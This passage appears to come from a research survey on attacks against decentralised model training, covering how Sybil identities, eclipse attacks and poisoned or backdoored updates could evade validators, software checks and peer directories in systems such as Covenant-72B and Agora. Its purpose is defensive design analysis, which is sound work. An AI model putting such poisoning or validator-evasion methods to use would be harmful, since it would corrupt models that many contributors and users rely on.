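*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could join through the Bittensor blockchain. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. In each round, participants uploaded their updates to online storage, a validator selected which ones to use, and everyone downloaded the same selection.

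The validator scores an update by how much it lowers the model's loss on small batches of text. It tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking of all of them. Each participant has its own assigned text. If an update improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text, the participant gets a negative score, which discourages copying. Before averaging the updates, the system rescales them relative to their median size so that no single update dominates the result.

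These rules make Sybils harder to run, because each one would probably need its own training on its own text to keep a good score. An attacker could not send one malicious model under many names, as in Werthenbach and Pouwelse's attack. Backdoors remain a concern, because the validator measures loss only on ordinary text. Participants can also read one another's updates in storage, so an attacker that uploads late may know what honest participants have sent. Pasquini and colleagues' state-override attack needs this kind of knowledge.

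In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. They split the model into seven stages, and each machine held only one. A service called the Authorizer admitted machines, checked their software and assigned each to a stage that needed more capacity. Contributors could not hold the first or last stage.

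Programs called trainers sent examples through the stages, giving more work to faster machines. Machines that held the same stage regularly averaged some of their parameters, but only the organisers' machines calculated the averages. A newcomer that had fallen behind took part in the averaging with zero weight for 500 training steps while it caught up. This rule was meant to keep outdated parameters out of the average, but it would also delay an attacker.

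An Agora contributor can't choose its neighbours, but it can gain influence by being fast, because the average gives more weight to machines that have processed more examples. The average is otherwise an ordinary mean, so a poisoned machine that passed the software check could have a large effect on its stage.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) presents a third system, also on Bittensor. An orchestrator distributes the model's layers among participants, and validators continually measure each participant's contribution to determine its pay.

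None of these systems lets participants choose whose models to average, so attacks on neighbour selection do not apply directly. An attacker would instead try to deceive the validator, pass the software check or manipulate the directory that machines use to find one another. Agora and the file-sharing network IPFS both keep their directories in a distributed hash table, a lookup table spread across the participants' machines. According to *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (2025), a few Sybils can hide a file on IPFS if their identifiers are close enough to the file's. In Agora, hiding honest machines this way could direct more work to an attacker's machines, although the Authorizer would first have to admit them.

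Other runs accept only approved participants. Lidin and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, which had up to 14 nodes, and Psyche Consilience as examples. Approval removes the need to identify strangers during training, but it limits who can contribute.

### What carries over to decentralised learning

A client that chooses neighbours at random should be about as exposed as a payment node, because the two find peers in similar ways. Suppose the client draws ten neighbours each round from lists in which attackers hold 16.2% of the entries, the share the Monero operator held. It would average in at least one malicious model in 83% of rounds. Attackers would make up a majority of its neighbours in only 0.2% of rounds, but the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is 19%.

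Selection by similarity also requires an attacker on the list to have a model, or a claim about one, that the client prefers. This should stop an operator with many addresses that sends crude models. But it could help an attacker that imitates the victim or forges its similarity, since a few places on the list might then be enough to be chosen in every round.

Being surrounded by attackers is worse for a learning client than for a payment node. *Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) explains that an eclipsed Bitcoin node can be misled about what is happening on the network but never accepts an invalid transaction or block. The node can check each one against fixed rules, but a learning client has no such rules for deciding whether a model is valid. A payment node can also catch up with the true blockchain once it finds an honest peer, whereas a backdoor may remain in a client's model after the attacker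 has gone.

Learning networks may also be much smaller, which makes the same attacker stronger. The next table compares Monero with an open network of 330 honest clients. In Monero, the test nodes connected with 11,468 peers outside the operator's cluster. The figure of 330 is the number of machines that contributed to Agora.

| Attacker's addresses | Share of identities on Monero | Share with 330 honest clients |
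|---|---|---|
| 254 (one full block) | 2% | 43% |
| 1,020 (the Monero eclipse attack) | 8% | 76% |
| 1,582 (the measured operator) | 12% | 83% |

The table assumes that an attacker needs only an address to join. Agora's software check and Covenant's requirement for costly hardware would exclude most of the attacker's identities, but a network of phones might have neither. Most simulations assume that 10% to 30% of participants are attackers, which is optimistic for a small open network without such a barrier.

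Membership is also less stable than in the Hopper simulations. Agora recorded 669 joins and 607 departures in 40 days, or about 32 changes a day. Each newcomer needs a first list of candidate neighbours, and Monero nodes were most vulnerable at that stage.

### Known institutions and open membership

The case for limiting who may join is strong when the participants are known institutions. Giving each member one credential removes Sybils, and the register of members can serve as a complete list of candidates, so an attacker can't bias how clients find one another. The remaining threat is a member that misbehaves or has been hacked. Such a member has only one identity but may know the other members, many of their models and the defence.

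A limit on each neighbour's influence suits that threat. A small group of participants may not need neighbour selection. If 20 hospitals all exchange models and two are malicious, every honest hospital has two malicious neighbours out of 19. If each hospital instead chose three neighbours by similarity, the two malicious hospitals could fill two of the three places by imitating it. But exchanging with everyone uses more bandwidth and loses some accuracy where the hospitals' data differ a lot.

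With open membership, a system can't assume an honest majority unless creating each identity takes substantial resources. Random selection is a better starting point than similarity if clients draw from many different address blocks and limit what each neighbour can do. It still gives every Sybil an equal chance of being selected, so it also needs a barrier to entry. Covenant's requirement to do useful training work is a promising barrier, but it depends on a validator that everyone trusts and on public data for scoring the work. Clients with private data would have to find another way to check the work.

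The most useful missing measurement is an attacker's share of neighbour places divided by its share of candidate lists. For the Monero operator, this ratio was about 0.4. Researchers could measure it in a working learning network by adding harmless imitators, with the participants' consent. A ratio near 1 would mean the attacker gains nothing from the selection rule, so designers should concentrate on identities and candidate lists. A ratio well above 1 under selection by similarity, but not under random selection, would be a strong reason to choose neighbours at random.

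Designers of open networks also need to know how much money, how much hardware and how many separate address blocks an attacker needs for each admitted identity, and how many identities an attacker can keep running for months. For networks of institutions, designers mainly need to know how often members with valid credentials send harmful models, whether deliberately or by mistake. Networks could begin to estimate this rate by recording every model that a client rejects, then investigating a random sample of those and a sample of the models that clients accept.
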